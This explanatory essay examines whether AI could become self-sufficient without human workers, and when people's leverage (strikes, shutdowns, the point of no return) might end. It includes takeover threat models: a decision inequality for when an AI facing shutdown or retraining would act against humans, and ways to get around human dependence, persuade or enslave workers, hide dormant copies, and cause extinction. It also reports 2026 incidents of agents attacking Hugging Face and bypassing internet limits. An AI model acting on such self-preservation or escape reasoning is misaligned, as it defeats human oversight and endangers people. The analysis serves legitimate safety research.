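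Binder holds technology fixed in his main calculation, while Forethought expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The first 12 doublings take 5.6 years and multiply the number of robots about 4,000-fold, and the next doubling takes about three weeks. The 12 doublings would take two years if the growth rate doubled after every one, and eight years if it doubled after every five.

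They expect doubling times to fall to a minimum of days or weeks, based on how quickly some animals breed, and calculate that Earth's energy supply would not stop growth before doubling times get that short. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each.

A commenter on Forethought's note objected that a solar panel must first return the energy used to make it. Another replied that this takes about a year only with current panels, and that duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a couple of days. The duckweed example shows that physics allows faster energy growth, but not that anyone could build such a technology soon.

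Building time is a more serious obstacle. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder shows what happens when new machines take a time τ to start working. If the economy would grow at rate a without the delay, it actually grows at the rate g that solves

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The table gives the doubling times for a delay of six months.

| Growth rate without delay, per year | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
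|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 8 | 1.0 month | 3.5 months |

Making production four times as efficient only halves the doubling time, from 7.3 to 3.5 months. Cheaper robots therefore can't bring doubling times down to weeks unless factories are also built much faster, and the experience curves that Davidson and Hadshar use measure cost rather than construction speed. They acknowledge that some kinds of factory or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

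Smaller machines might get around the delay. An engineer who commented on Binder's post estimated that a self-copying machine shop one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster at small scale. But the shop would eventually have to make full-sized products, and the engineer could not work out how to divide its output between those and copies of itself.

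Binder's own estimate of the doubling time also falls, to four to eight months, once he lets production methods change. For example, factories without people need no offices, and 1947 methods used less machinery and more labor, which suits an economy where labor is nearly free.

### When better software arrives all at once

The window would close fastest if a much better controller reached all the robots already installed. Nothing would have to be built, and the replacement times for many inputs would fall together within days.

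The effect of this would depend on how many robots existed. If output doubled every year from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, the world would have made about 110,000 by the end of 2027, a million by the end of 2030 and 33 million by the end of 2035. A perfect controller would replace few of the workers AI relies on if it arrived in 2027, and possibly most of them if it arrived in 2035. Slow progress on controllers could make the window close more suddenly if factories kept making robots in the meantime.

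Tens of millions of robots are not very likely to be in place before a sudden improvement makes them useful. Owners would buy that many only if the robots could already do useful work, and by then the robots would have taken over some of the jobs. A sudden improvement would still matter for the jobs they could not yet do, such as repairing the machines in a chip factory.

Stockpiles can end strikers' leverage without better robots, because they lengthen a company's endurance. In the example above, a company that kept a year's supply of chips in a warehouse could keep expanding for 14 months of a chip strike instead of two. The strikers can hold out for only a year, so they would lose their leverage at once instead of after 2.3 years. But chips lose value quickly in storage, so few companies would hold that many unless they expected a strike. Solar panels and large batteries earn money even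 if no strike comes, so companies have ordinary reasons to install them.

### Whether an AI would wait for self-sufficiency

An AI system that wanted to escape human control might not wait until it could manage without people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, describes a scenario in which losing to a powerful AI looks like everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues in response that killing everyone while the AI still needed people would be suicidal, because without power crews and chip engineers it would soon lose its electricity and eventually its hardware.

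The AI Impacts post considers several ways an AI could get around its need for skilled people. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but most people have such hands and still need years to learn a skilled trade. If the AI practiced every trade beforehand, people would notice, though they might ask it to demonstrate that it could copy itself, which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request. The AI could also persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but this would be harder than winning over a small group because they live in many countries and hold different beliefs.

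*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that people would see a conventional build-up of robots and attack it before it was finished. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, thought that an AI's cheapest and quickest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

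The main reply is that an AI could act before it had a working supply chain, as long as it was confident it could build one before its stocks ran out. With everyone gone, it would have the world's existing chips, fuel and machines to itself, and could put off making new chips for years.

This reply depends heavily on time. Globaia's atlas divides the AI supply chain into 109 stages. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of mastering each stage on its first attempt, and the stages were independent, it would have a 33 percent chance of mastering them all. If its chance were 90 percent per attempt but its stocks lasted long enough for three attempts at each stage, the chance of mastering them all would rise to about 90 percent. The true figure would be lower, because failed attempts often share a cause, such as a missing tool. Large stocks still make up for a lot of inexperience, but inputs that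 run out quickly, above all electricity, allow very few attempts.

Others reply that an AI facing shutdown may gamble. It would have nothing to lose if waiting meant that people would certainly shut it down or retrain it to have different goals. Suppose p is its chance of rebuilding if it acts now, q the chance that people stop it if it waits, s its chance of success if they don't, and u the share of its goals that would survive retraining. It does better by acting now if

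p > (1 − q)s + qu

Suppose p = 0.1 and s = 0.9. If the AI thinks people have an even chance of stopping it and that retraining would erase its goals, waiting is worth 0.45, so it waits. If it is instead 95 percent sure that they will stop it, waiting is worth 0.045, so it acts. But if it is 95 percent sure and retraining would preserve a fifth of its goals, waiting is worth about 0.24, so it waits. This last case matches a counter-reply that the AI might prefer a partial compromise, or might first change itself in a way it found acceptable.

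The inequality and AI Impacts both assume a system that weighs long-term outcomes. The post notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. It also concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, so an AI might do something similar. Dependence on people gives a patient AI a good reason not to kill them, but it protects them much less from an AI that expects to lose everything soon. It also does little to stop an AI from taking control of people it keeps alive.

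### Which assumptions decide the matter

The power crews in the example would lose their leverage after 2.3 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | When the power crews lose their leverage |
|---|---|
| Replacement time halves every two years, because power plants need their own technology | After 9 years |
| The owner stores two months of energy instead of ten days | At once |
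| The owner installs panels and batteries that last for years | At once |
| The public will go without AI services for only a week | At once |
| Robots need at least two weeks to reach and restart a plant | Never, through better robots alone |

The first row reflects the dispute between Cotra and Lee over whether one kind of robot will learn most jobs at about the same time, which makes a difference of seven years here. Binder's and Forethought's estimates of how fast factories could multiply do little to settle it. In the last row, the crews have a lasting advantage only if the owner hasn't put robots inside the plants beforehand.

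The three changes that end the leverage suddenly need no progress in robotics. Owners can store more energy or install panels and batteries with today's technology, and the public can come to rely on AI services while people still do nearly all the physical work. The time it takes to double the electricity supply in Binder's model is therefore not a safe estimate of how long people have. For an AI that might act on its own, the assumptions that matter most are how likely it thinks a shutdown is and how many times its stocks would let it try to rebuild.

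## How the chance to reverse course could end while AI still needs people

People could keep their leverage over AI for years and never use it. To withhold electricity or repairs, workers need time to organize, a public that will put up with the shortage, and broad agreement that the danger is real. All three could disappear while machines still can't run a power plant.

### The point of no return

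In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people planning careers in reducing AI risk should ask when people like them would lose the ability to reduce it significantly, rather than when AI systems would hold political power and give people orders. They might lose that ability years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch, such as the world economy doubling within four years. In Binder's model of an industrial boom, the first doubling takes about four years, so the boom could come too late to serve as a warning.

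Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen:

- A company has built a highly capable AI system and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. Other developers will soon have their own version, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release it, and the only way to oppose it will be with another unaligned system.
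- Weaker, specialized systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools, and politics becomes so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously. The people trying to reduce the risk might also fall out with one another or lose their own good judgment.

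In each example, people could still be doing nearly all the physical work. Chip engineers could do little to stop the rival developers, who would already have the chips they needed. Power crews could cut off those developers' electricity within days, but they would have little time to learn of the danger and act. If AI were earning a great deal of money, the crews would have time, but the public wouldn't want a shutdown. If persuasion had destroyed shared judgment, people couldn't agree that anything needs shutting down.

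The rival developers example is the weakest of the three because it assumes that persuasion is the only way to stop them. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and a government that took the threat seriously could disconnect their data centers.

### Whether influence ends on a particular day

One objection to Kokotajlo is that people lose influence gradually, so the loss has no single date. Kokotajlo accepts that it might take several years and might already have begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) also argues that people lose control incrementally. It says that human oversight is already eroding, and that developers often dismiss worrying behavior in AI products as "glitches".

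The objection is right that any date depends on an arbitrary threshold. If people's influence over AI fell by 20 percent a year, it would reach half its present level after 3.1 years, a quarter after 6.2 and a tenth after 10.3, so two people who agreed on every fact could name dates seven years apart. Kokotajlo describes the date both as when it is too late to change direction and as when people have "significantly less influence" than before, which could come much sooner.

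Plans take time, so the last chance to start one can pass unnoticed. Suppose governments need five years to negotiate a treaty on AI and at least a quarter of their present influence to enforce it. They would have to start within about 15 months, and nothing visible would happen on the day it became too late. Kokotajlo quotes a similar point from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks people should focus on the time when they can still act, because a catastrophe such as severe climate change can arrive long after the actions that caused it.

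The date also depends on whose influence we mean. Kokotajlo was writing about a fairly small community of people who worry about AI risk, and a legislature or an army might still be able to change course long after that community could not. Influence can also recover, for instance when an accident alarms the public. A point of no return is therefore best seen as the last day a particular group could start a particular plan in time for it to work, and groups with faster plans would have later dates.

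### How institutions could stop needing most people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain in detail how people could lose influence without any AI trying to take it. They think economies and governments work in people's favor partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because these institutions need people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

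Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 percent of output for over a century. Companies therefore mostly sell to people who earn their money by working for companies. Governments depend on people too. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order and have families among the people they police.

Competition could remove these needs one at a time. A company whose managers check every purchase may lose business to one that lets an AI system decide in seconds. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software, which makes software cheaper to use. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers pay for the training, so the remaining workers become less skilled and employers have more reason to use AI. Governments feel similar pressure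 from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

People could lose leverage over their government while AI still needs them, because tax revenue could shift from wages to profits. Suppose a government collects $60 billion a year from wages and $40 billion from company profits. If AI then halves wages and doubles profits, the government collects $30 billion from wages and $80 billion from profits. Its total revenue has grown, but the share that comes from people's work has fallen from 60 percent to 27 percent. A general strike would now threaten far less of the government's income.

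Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to check another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government gives people a share of AI profits, those who live on the payments depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. If it regulates companies, they can use their profits to influence the politicians who are meant to regulate them.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. People might not resist relative disempowerment, since it could feel like prosperity.

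The best historical evidence for this account comes from the oil-rich states that Binder mentioned, but there are exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for people that helped create them. Retired people also keep much political influence in many countries, although few of them work. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and working people staff the governments that pay pensions.

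AI could still need some people without needing most of them. If 30 million workers sustain it, they make up about 0.4 percent of the world's population. Everyone else could lose their economic importance, and much of the political influence that came with it, while AI still depended on miners and technicians.

### When switching AI off costs too much

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe a related process. At first AI systems write emails and handle office tasks. Later they supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to follow, and other companies need AI to keep up. Each decision to hand over more work looks sensible at the time because it saves time or money. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "irreversible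 entanglement" and compare it to the power grid, which nobody could shut off without enormous harm.

Entanglement works by shortening the time people can hold out. In the last section's example, power crews could hold out for three weeks against data centers with ten days of stored energy. Suppose that, every two years, growing reliance on AI halves the time the crews can hold out. By the same formula as for falling replacement times, they would lose their leverage after 2 × log₂(21 / 10), or about 2.1 years. Machines would still need eight months to replace the crews, but the public could no longer endure a blackout long enough to stop the AI.

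"Irreversible" may be too strong, however, because people can prepare for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes stopping AI systems that have escaped control by targeting the data centers, networks, power, factories and robots they need to keep running. In the worst cases, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage. Gruetzemacher therefore wants them to secure food, medicine and backup electricity beforehand, partly because leaders who expect manageable harm are more likely to order a shutdown. In the example above, reserves that doubled the holding-out time to six weeks would preserve the crews' leverage for another two years.

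A short shutdown might still fail. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system that resists could hide dormant copies of itself on many devices and return when the power came back. Finding and removing those copies before restoring normal service could take much longer than the outage.

Someone other than the owner might also shut the AI down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. A rival state would avoid most of the damage from the outage, so entanglement would discourage it less than it would discourage the owner. But the rival would risk a war, and the outage would harm it too if it relied on the same systems.

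### Mutual dependence as a restraint

The main argument against these accounts is that dependence restrains AI as well as people. If an AI system, or the company that owns it, needs miners, line crews and chip engineers, it has reason to keep them healthy, trained and willing to work. Those workers in turn need hospitals, schools and shops, so a large part of ordinary society would have to continue. Kulveit and colleagues accept that something similar held in the past, when societies' reliance on people left people some influence and caused systems that neglected basic needs to collapse eventually.

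As long as AI depends on people, society also keeps the practical means to change course. Utilities employ people who know how to disconnect a data center, and companies employ technicians who can enter the building. These workers can talk to each other and form unions.

But an AI system or its owner could need people's work without giving them a say. Britain relied on workers in the Gold Coast for decades while it governed them from London. The AI or its owner could use bribes or threats to make the few essential workers comply. In a dispute, the side that can wait longer tends to win, and a hospital that relied on AI to manage its drugs and staff might be in trouble within hours of an AI shutdown.

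The Gold Coast is also evidence for the other side, because its people regained control of their government after generations without it, partly because Britain still needed their cooperation. Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider disempowerment permanent while a large workforce could still stop AI by striking. By that standard, the chance to reverse course would end before AI became self-sufficient only if people also lost the ability to organize or to survive the strike. Persuasion tools threaten people's ability to organize, and entanglement threatens their ability to survive a strike, so both are more worrying than a decline in political influence alone.

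### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, this would require AI systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. It notes that some experts find this implausible while others think it could end in human extinction. In February 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked another company that July, the report found that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause such a loss.

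Under this definition, regaining control may be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Gruetzemacher adopts the definition and treats the line between the two as the most important one, because governments can plan a response only to the first. If engineers install a physical switch that cuts power to a data center and that no software can override, people could regain, with difficulty, control they would otherwise have lost permanently. Whether people could recover therefore depends on their own preparations as well as on what AI can do.

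The rest of the definition fits gradual disempowerment poorly. In an economy run by AI, each system might obey the company that owns it, so no system would be outside anyone's control, yet nobody could change the direction of the economy. The report focuses on "active" loss of control and treats "passive" loss, through over-reliance on AI, as a separate problem. Gruetzemacher includes gradual disempowerment as a kind of accidental loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people cede control passively, if they have no clear path to regaining it.

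*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. For example, if AI-run trading and logistics failed in ways that nobody could repair, people would have lost control of their economy even though no AI had taken charge of it. Checking only whether an AI is in power would miss this kind of loss.

### Extinction and lasting disempowerment

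AI's self-sufficiency matters much more for extinction than for disempowerment. In 2025, RAND, an American research organization, studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarized it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that no scenario could conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, and examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

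Some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of diseases could kill nearly everyone if the AI also reached the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tons of very potent greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could also make the planet uninhabitable.

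Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to succeed. The table compares them with what lasting disempowerment would require.

| RAND's condition for extinction | Does lasting disempowerment require it? |
|---|---|
| The AI has the objective of causing extinction | No, companies and governments could bring disempowerment about while pursuing their own interests |
| It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants | No, people might hand over important systems willingly |
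| It persuades people to help it and hide what it is doing | No, people might cooperate openly because it pays |
| It can keep operating without people to support it | No, people could go on maintaining it |

The fourth condition is needed because society would begin to collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to keep acting after that. This is a weaker requirement than Cotra's self-sufficiency, because the AI would have to keep running only until it had killed the last survivors, perhaps on stored energy and existing servers, and would not have to rebuild anything. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could therefore meet the condition earlier than one that did.

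Critics of the RAND study object that a system much more intelligent than the people who wrote it would not be limited to the three methods it examined. They also say the study asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. They cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of nine million. Once an AI had control, they argue, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

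The objection about methods has some force, but it is hard to test because nobody can list methods that nobody has thought of. The argument about control is stronger, but it concerns an omission that was outside the study's scope. Rotterdam also shows how hard it is to tell when a defeat is permanent. The Netherlands was free again five years later because other countries were still fighting Germany. If all of humanity lost control to AI, there would be no outside allies to reverse the loss, so recovery would depend on what people could still refuse to do.

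### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence that companies can still stop their most advanced AI work when they choose to. On July 20, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

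Anthropic's models had also broken into three organizations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause most remaining work with its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety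 tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These decisions count against the most pessimistic reading of Kokotajlo's first two examples. The companies gave up time and probably revenue, and staff could still halt the training. But this was an easy case, because the systems were running on the companies' own machines and customers could keep using older models. The pauses did not show what would happen if hospitals or payrolls had to go without AI. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, about a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. A faster or better-hidden attack might have done its damage before anyone knew which machines to stop.

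Each company also acted alone. Five days after news of OpenAI's September pause, Google announced a new frontier model, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). If rivals' abilities double every four months, a company that pauses for two weeks falls only about 8 percent behind, but one that pauses for six months would face rivals almost three times as capable. Anthropic had already taken the risk of falling behind into account in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

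## Forecast dates and the signs to watch

How long people have to prepare depends on when AI could stop needing them. Forecasts range from the early 2030s to never, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

### When AI could manage without people

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. When Cotra and Lee debated the question in June, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, or about 2076, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

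Cotra has also dated some narrower milestones. Planned Obsolescence applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, making six milestones. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports her medians for two of the six: early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The post's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034. Its production milestone is broader than Cotra's because it also requires AI to contribute more than people to everything needed to win a war.

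In June Cotra still gave self-sufficiency a 50 percent chance within ten years, or by about 2036, which is four years after her median for production parity. The two dates can be consistent because parity doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. If removing the people cut chip output by 95 percent and removing the AIs cut it by 96 percent, chipmaking would have reached parity, but the 5 percent that the AIs could produce alone might not replace chips as fast as they failed. Cotra may expect the step from parity to self-sufficiency to take several years, or "ten years" may have been a round number.

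Redwood Research warns that the gap between two milestones' median dates can be longer than the typical wait between them, because a few scenarios in which each step takes very long push the later median out. In its own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but it expects the wait to be about 1.75 years. The 2.5 years between Cotra's two parity dates may likewise overstate how long she expects production to lag behind research.

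### The November forecasts

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to Cotra's research parity, which she had expected three years later. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

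The models behind this forecast gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had previously given even odds that such a researcher would arrive before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new forecast went somewhat too far and put the chance for 2027 a little below 50 percent.

The evidence for the speedup depends partly on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), thezvi concedes that the released models alone could support the case that progress has continued at its old pace apart from one jump, but that case is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are included. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures on how OpenAI and Google use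 AI in their own work. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* adds that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could hold progress back more than expected.

Some of the most alarming dates are for losing control of AI, not for AI replacing human labor. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within 6 to 12 months. Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. AI systems could take over in this sense while people still repaired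 the servers. He stressed that no model or set of comparable cases can give a reliable estimate of the risk.

| Forecast | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee, June 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10 percent by 2046, median about 2076, 10 to 20 percent never |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in AI research, then in AI production | Medians of early 2030 and mid-2032 |
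| Redwood Research, March 2026 | Parity in AI research, then in AI production and war | Medians of early 2031 and late 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" by late 2029 |

If a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027 and production parity followed after Cotra's 2.5 years, parity would come around 2030. Denain and Rivière's higher estimate for a sudden breakthrough at the end of 2027 is that factories would be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Even that would not give AI tens of millions of robot workers by then. Parity around 2030 would therefore require AI to manage with far fewer workers than it uses now, or to use some other kind of machine.

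### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

Lee told Cotra that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. His doubts are about robot bodies, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would change his date much less than hers. She expects AI systems at that level to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

Lee guesses that 10 to 20 years would pass between the first robot with all the abilities of a person and at least 100 million affordable ones. Counting back from his forecast of 2076, the first such robot would arrive between 2056 and 2066. If AI were clever enough by 2036, that would be 20 to 30 years later. Cotra allows no more than a couple of years between AI being able to do the work and AI companies using it widely, because she expects earlier systems to have already automated much of the stack. Her date therefore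 requires machines that can do every job by about 2034.

In the debate, Cotra asked what Lee would conclude if the number of robots that everyone agreed were as good as human bodies doubled every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee accepted that manufacturing and cost become very predictable once such growth begins, but said there was no guarantee the robots would be easy to repair. If humanoid output doubled every year from its 2025 level, the total built would pass 100 million in 2037, a year after Cotra's date. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids are the start of that trend. Cotra thinks better software might make them useful, while Lee thinks they are too fragile and clumsy to count.

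Lee reasons from the precedents of self-driving cars and delivery robots, while Cotra reasons from language models. Her 50 percent estimate also depends partly on companies automating factories and research in parallel, and she thinks AI might find a biological route that doesn't need humanoid robots.

Cotra's lag of two years seems too short, because someone has to build the robots after the software works. Lee's median seems too late. If a good robot appeared in 2036, his own lag of 10 to 20 years would lead to 2046 to 2056, so his later date depends on robot hands and motors improving very slowly. Progress in hands and motors over the next few years will therefore be better evidence of which forecast is right than further progress in office work.

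### Counting the people AI could not do without

The table lists six signs that AI's need for people is shrinking, or that people are losing the ability to use it.

| Sign | Who could measure it | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| People AI could not do without | Research groups, with national statistics agencies | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess |
| Human hours per megawatt in data centers | Operators, their insurers and local authorities | Companies rarely publish it |
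| Days a fab or power plant runs unstaffed | Owners and energy regulators | Hours for parts of a fab, perhaps days to weeks for a gas plant |
| Humanoid output and time between repairs | Industry associations and large buyers | About 16,000 built in 2025, while makers rarely publish repair intervals |
| Share of robot parts made without people | Auditors with access to suppliers | Probably near zero, counted from the mine onward |
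| Ability to run essential services with AI off | Regulators, through drills | Probably high, since most services ran without AI a few years ago |

The headcount would come from the survey Cotra proposed to map the production stack. The survey would record what people and robots do at each step, how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems, and how many people could die today without affecting those systems. If her dates are right, robots should take over more of the mapped tasks every few years. In 2023, researchers in Japan made an early attempt at something similar by listing 21 technical obstacles to AI that could sustain itself. ChatGPT rated the difficulty of each obstacle, so the ratings are weak evidence of which would be overcome last.

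Anyone who ran the survey would have to decide how to count people whose work supports both AI and everyone else. Suppose a power plant has 100 staff and sends 5 percent of its electricity to data centers. Dividing the staff by electricity use assigns five people to AI. But if the plant needs at least 60 people to run, AI depends on all 60. Across mines, ports and refineries, the choice of method could change the total more than tenfold.

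The number of people AI needs also depends on the period. AI systems can run through next week without anyone at ASML coming to work, but a survey of what AI needs for the next 20 years has to include ASML's staff. Separate counts for a day, a month, a year and a decade would show which workers have leverage over AI that is already running and which have leverage only over AI's growth.

If the decline were steady, we could test Cotra's forecast by checking whether the number of people halved about every eight months, the rate needed to fall from 30 million to 1,000 in ten years. But she expects general-purpose robots to take over many jobs at around the same time, so the count could stay flat for years and then collapse. A flat count would then falsely reassure people shortly before the collapse.

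Growth can hide automation too. If the labor needed per unit of computing power halved every year while computing power doubled, total labor would stay the same. The survey should report both total labor and labor per unit of computing power. A falling total also doesn't show who remains. A thousand people with rare skills in four countries would be much harder to replace or coerce than a thousand who need only steady hands and an earpiece for instructions.

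### Hours and days without staff

Data center operators already know how many hours their technicians, electricians, guards and cleaners work, so human hours per megawatt would be one of the easiest signs to collect. But it could mislead badly, because newer machines use more power in the same space. Suppose 20 technicians, each working 1,800 hours a year, look after 1,000 racks that draw 40 kilowatts each. That comes to 900 hours per megawatt a year. If the owner swaps in racks that draw 120 kilowatts and keeps the same staff, the figure drops to 300, even if the building has no robots.

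Operators can also cut the hours people work on site by leaving dead servers alone, or by shipping whole racks back to the manufacturer, where people repair them. Measuring human hours per completed repair, including factory work, would avoid most of these problems. A real sign of automation would be a site that replaced failed parts as quickly as before with fewer hours of human work in total, including work done elsewhere.

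How long a plant can run without staff is a more relevant sign because it measures endurance directly. Companies would naturally publicize their longest run, which is a poor guide to a typical one. If faults that need a person occur at random, once every 30 days on average, and ten plants each try to run unstaffed, the longest of the ten runs will last about 88 days on average. The company could announce a run of nearly three months even though the average run was one month.

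An owner who knows the date of a test will replace worn parts and fill the gas tanks beforehand, which can make the plant look more self-sufficient than it is. Staff in a remote control room may also correct faults, in which case people are still running the plant even though nobody is on site. A useful test of a fab would last a full production cycle of three months or more, with no remote help or deliveries, and end with a count of the working chips.

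### Robots and their repairs

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would change his mind, and he regards them as an early warning sign. If robots in general improve quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still do an essential part of the work. If humanoids take over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so.

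Cotra thinks this puts too much weight on humanoids. She would also count specialized machines that take over more of the stack, though she accepts that the last step may need humanoids or something more exotic. She would plot the quality of robot hands alongside the number of humanoids, and find out whether nobody can build a great hand for $100 million or nobody has thought it worth the money. On the software side, she expected general-purpose robot control to improve noticeably within a couple of years and said she would move her dates later if progress stagnated. GPT-6 Astra's results that September were an early sign in her favor, but they came from simulated arms.

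The number of humanoid robots produced is a poor guide on its own, because laboratories and marketing departments buy many of them today and a government could order thousands for prestige. The time between repairs is harder to inflate, provided the figures come from buyers who use the robots every day.

The time between repairs would also show how many people a robot workforce still needed. Suppose there are 50 million robots, and each breakdown takes a person five hours to fix. If each robot broke down once a week, repairs would require over 6 million full-time workers. That would fall to about 1.4 million at one breakdown a month, and 120,000 at one a year. A robot that lasts a year between repairs would bring AI much closer to self-sufficiency than one that lasts a week, even if both did the same work.

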